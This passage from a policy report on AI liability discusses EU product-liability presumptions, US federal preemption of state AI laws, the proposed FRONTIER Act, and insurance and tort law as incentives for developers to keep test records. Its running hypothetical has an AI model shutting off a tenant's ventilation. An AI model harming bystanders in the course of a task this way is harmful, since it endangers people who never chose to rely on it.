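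If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs are used to this from discovery, but many European courts have been much less willing to order it. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
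- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. It can presume causation in the same way. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

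Suppose the tenant lives in Germany and the developer released its model after the deadline. The first presumption might not help her, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. A developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose. This leaves some room for the deliberate ignorance that Wagner described.

But the tenant could argue that turning off the ventilation was an obvious malfunction, or that the model is too complex for her to prove exactly what went wrong. If the court agreed, the developer would have to show that its model was not defective, and it would have no test results to use as evidence. The missing record would then hurt the developer far more than in an American negligence case.

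The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let a court presume that a developer had breached its duty of care if the developer refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so European claimants who rely on fault must depend on each country's rules of evidence. Someone harmed by a model that ran only inside the company might have to bring such a claim.

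### Could Congress override the state laws?

Congress could undo much of the American law described in this section. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and an executive order can't repeal a state law.

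Federal pressure can stop a state bill. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable." The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July. It followed a bipartisan draft that proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, it would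 create federal requirements for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law in place, which should include negligence, so the tenant could probably still sue. Victims of a larger disaster might lose a state safety statute as a benchmark for reasonable care, though they could perhaps use the federal duties instead. The Act does not propose overriding tort law itself, which would weaken the incentives in this report much more.

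On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to a *Politico* report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves her version's prospects, but Trump could veto it. In early December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

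### What an insurer can ask for

An insurer can demand a developer's records before anyone is hurt, and without any new statute. It can ask for test results before it agrees to cover a model, charge more if they are poor, and make certain procedures a condition of the policy. It can also refuse to pay if the developer misled it. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, the electronics company International Control Services, had misstated how it protected its computers against unauthorised logins. The customer agreed to give up the policy. Cases like this give whoever signs an application a good reason to check that it is true.

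Our developer would have to explain to an underwriter why it had no test reports. It might get expensive cover, or none.

Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for some of the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses more than make up for moral hazard. Critics can point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout thinks insurers can do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and harm people other than a company's customers. Customers who fear a product is dangerous can put some pressure on the seller by buying another one, but bystanders like the tenant can't.

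Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself in frontier AI. He proposes legally requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. Developers then couldn't shop around for the least demanding insurer, and as joint owners they would have a financial reason to scrutinise a careless member. He would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone. Even under his proposal, the worst losses may exceed what any insurer can pay. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.

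*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, describes how lawyers took charge of investigations after data breaches and often discouraged investigators from writing full reports, because plaintiffs might obtain them. As a result, cyber insurers had trouble learning which precautions worked. An insurer's demand for records can therefore fail when a company fears they will be used against it in court. The demand is more likely to succeed before a release, when nobody is planning a lawsuit and the developer needs the policy.

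### How much should liability have to do?

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance. He argues that regulators can make companies adopt established safety practices but are poorly placed to make them look for new ones, and that strict liability would make them look. He accepts that a model's risks are hard to judge, but thinks a jury is better placed to judge them than a regulator because it can study how a particular system failed.

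Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors put up enough money to cover the risk themselves. Weil admits that this is something of a hybrid between liability and regulation. It would also encourage reviewable records more than the rest of his scheme would, since the developer would have to convince a sceptical outsider before release.

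Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until there is proper regulation, and as a useful supplement afterwards. They think courts spread across many states may be harder for the industry to capture than one agency. Damages would also add to the cost of breaking a regulator's rules, which matters most where the regulator would struggle to detect violations. But courts develop the law slowly, and settlements usually set no precedent.

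Ramakrishnan worries that liability rewards ignorance, and considers liability inadequate without regulation that applies before anyone is hurt. Schwarcz and Wolff are similarly sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They draw on cybersecurity, where years of lawsuits and insurance have not reliably made companies more secure.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, distrusts the courts for a different reason. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he writes that judges, juries and scholars built America's system of strict liability largely without a legislative vote, and he compares its results to a casino's. He fears that it could end software companies' rapid innovation. He would consider a compromise that gives a safe harbour to developers that meet industry best practices and leaves others free to ignore those practices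 and risk being sued. More ambitiously, he suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between a developer and each business customer, in exchange for protection from tort claims.

The tenant is a difficult case for that idea, because she has no contract with the developer. Ball allows that contracts could compensate third parties, but a developer and a property company have little reason to offer her much unless the law requires it. He also concedes that his contracts probably wouldn't cover catastrophes, and that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

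Ramakrishnan has the better argument about records, as long as somebody checks that developers obey the rules. Weil's compulsory insurance could also work before release, but a developer whose investors were willing to cover the risk could still deploy its model without showing an insurer any test reports.
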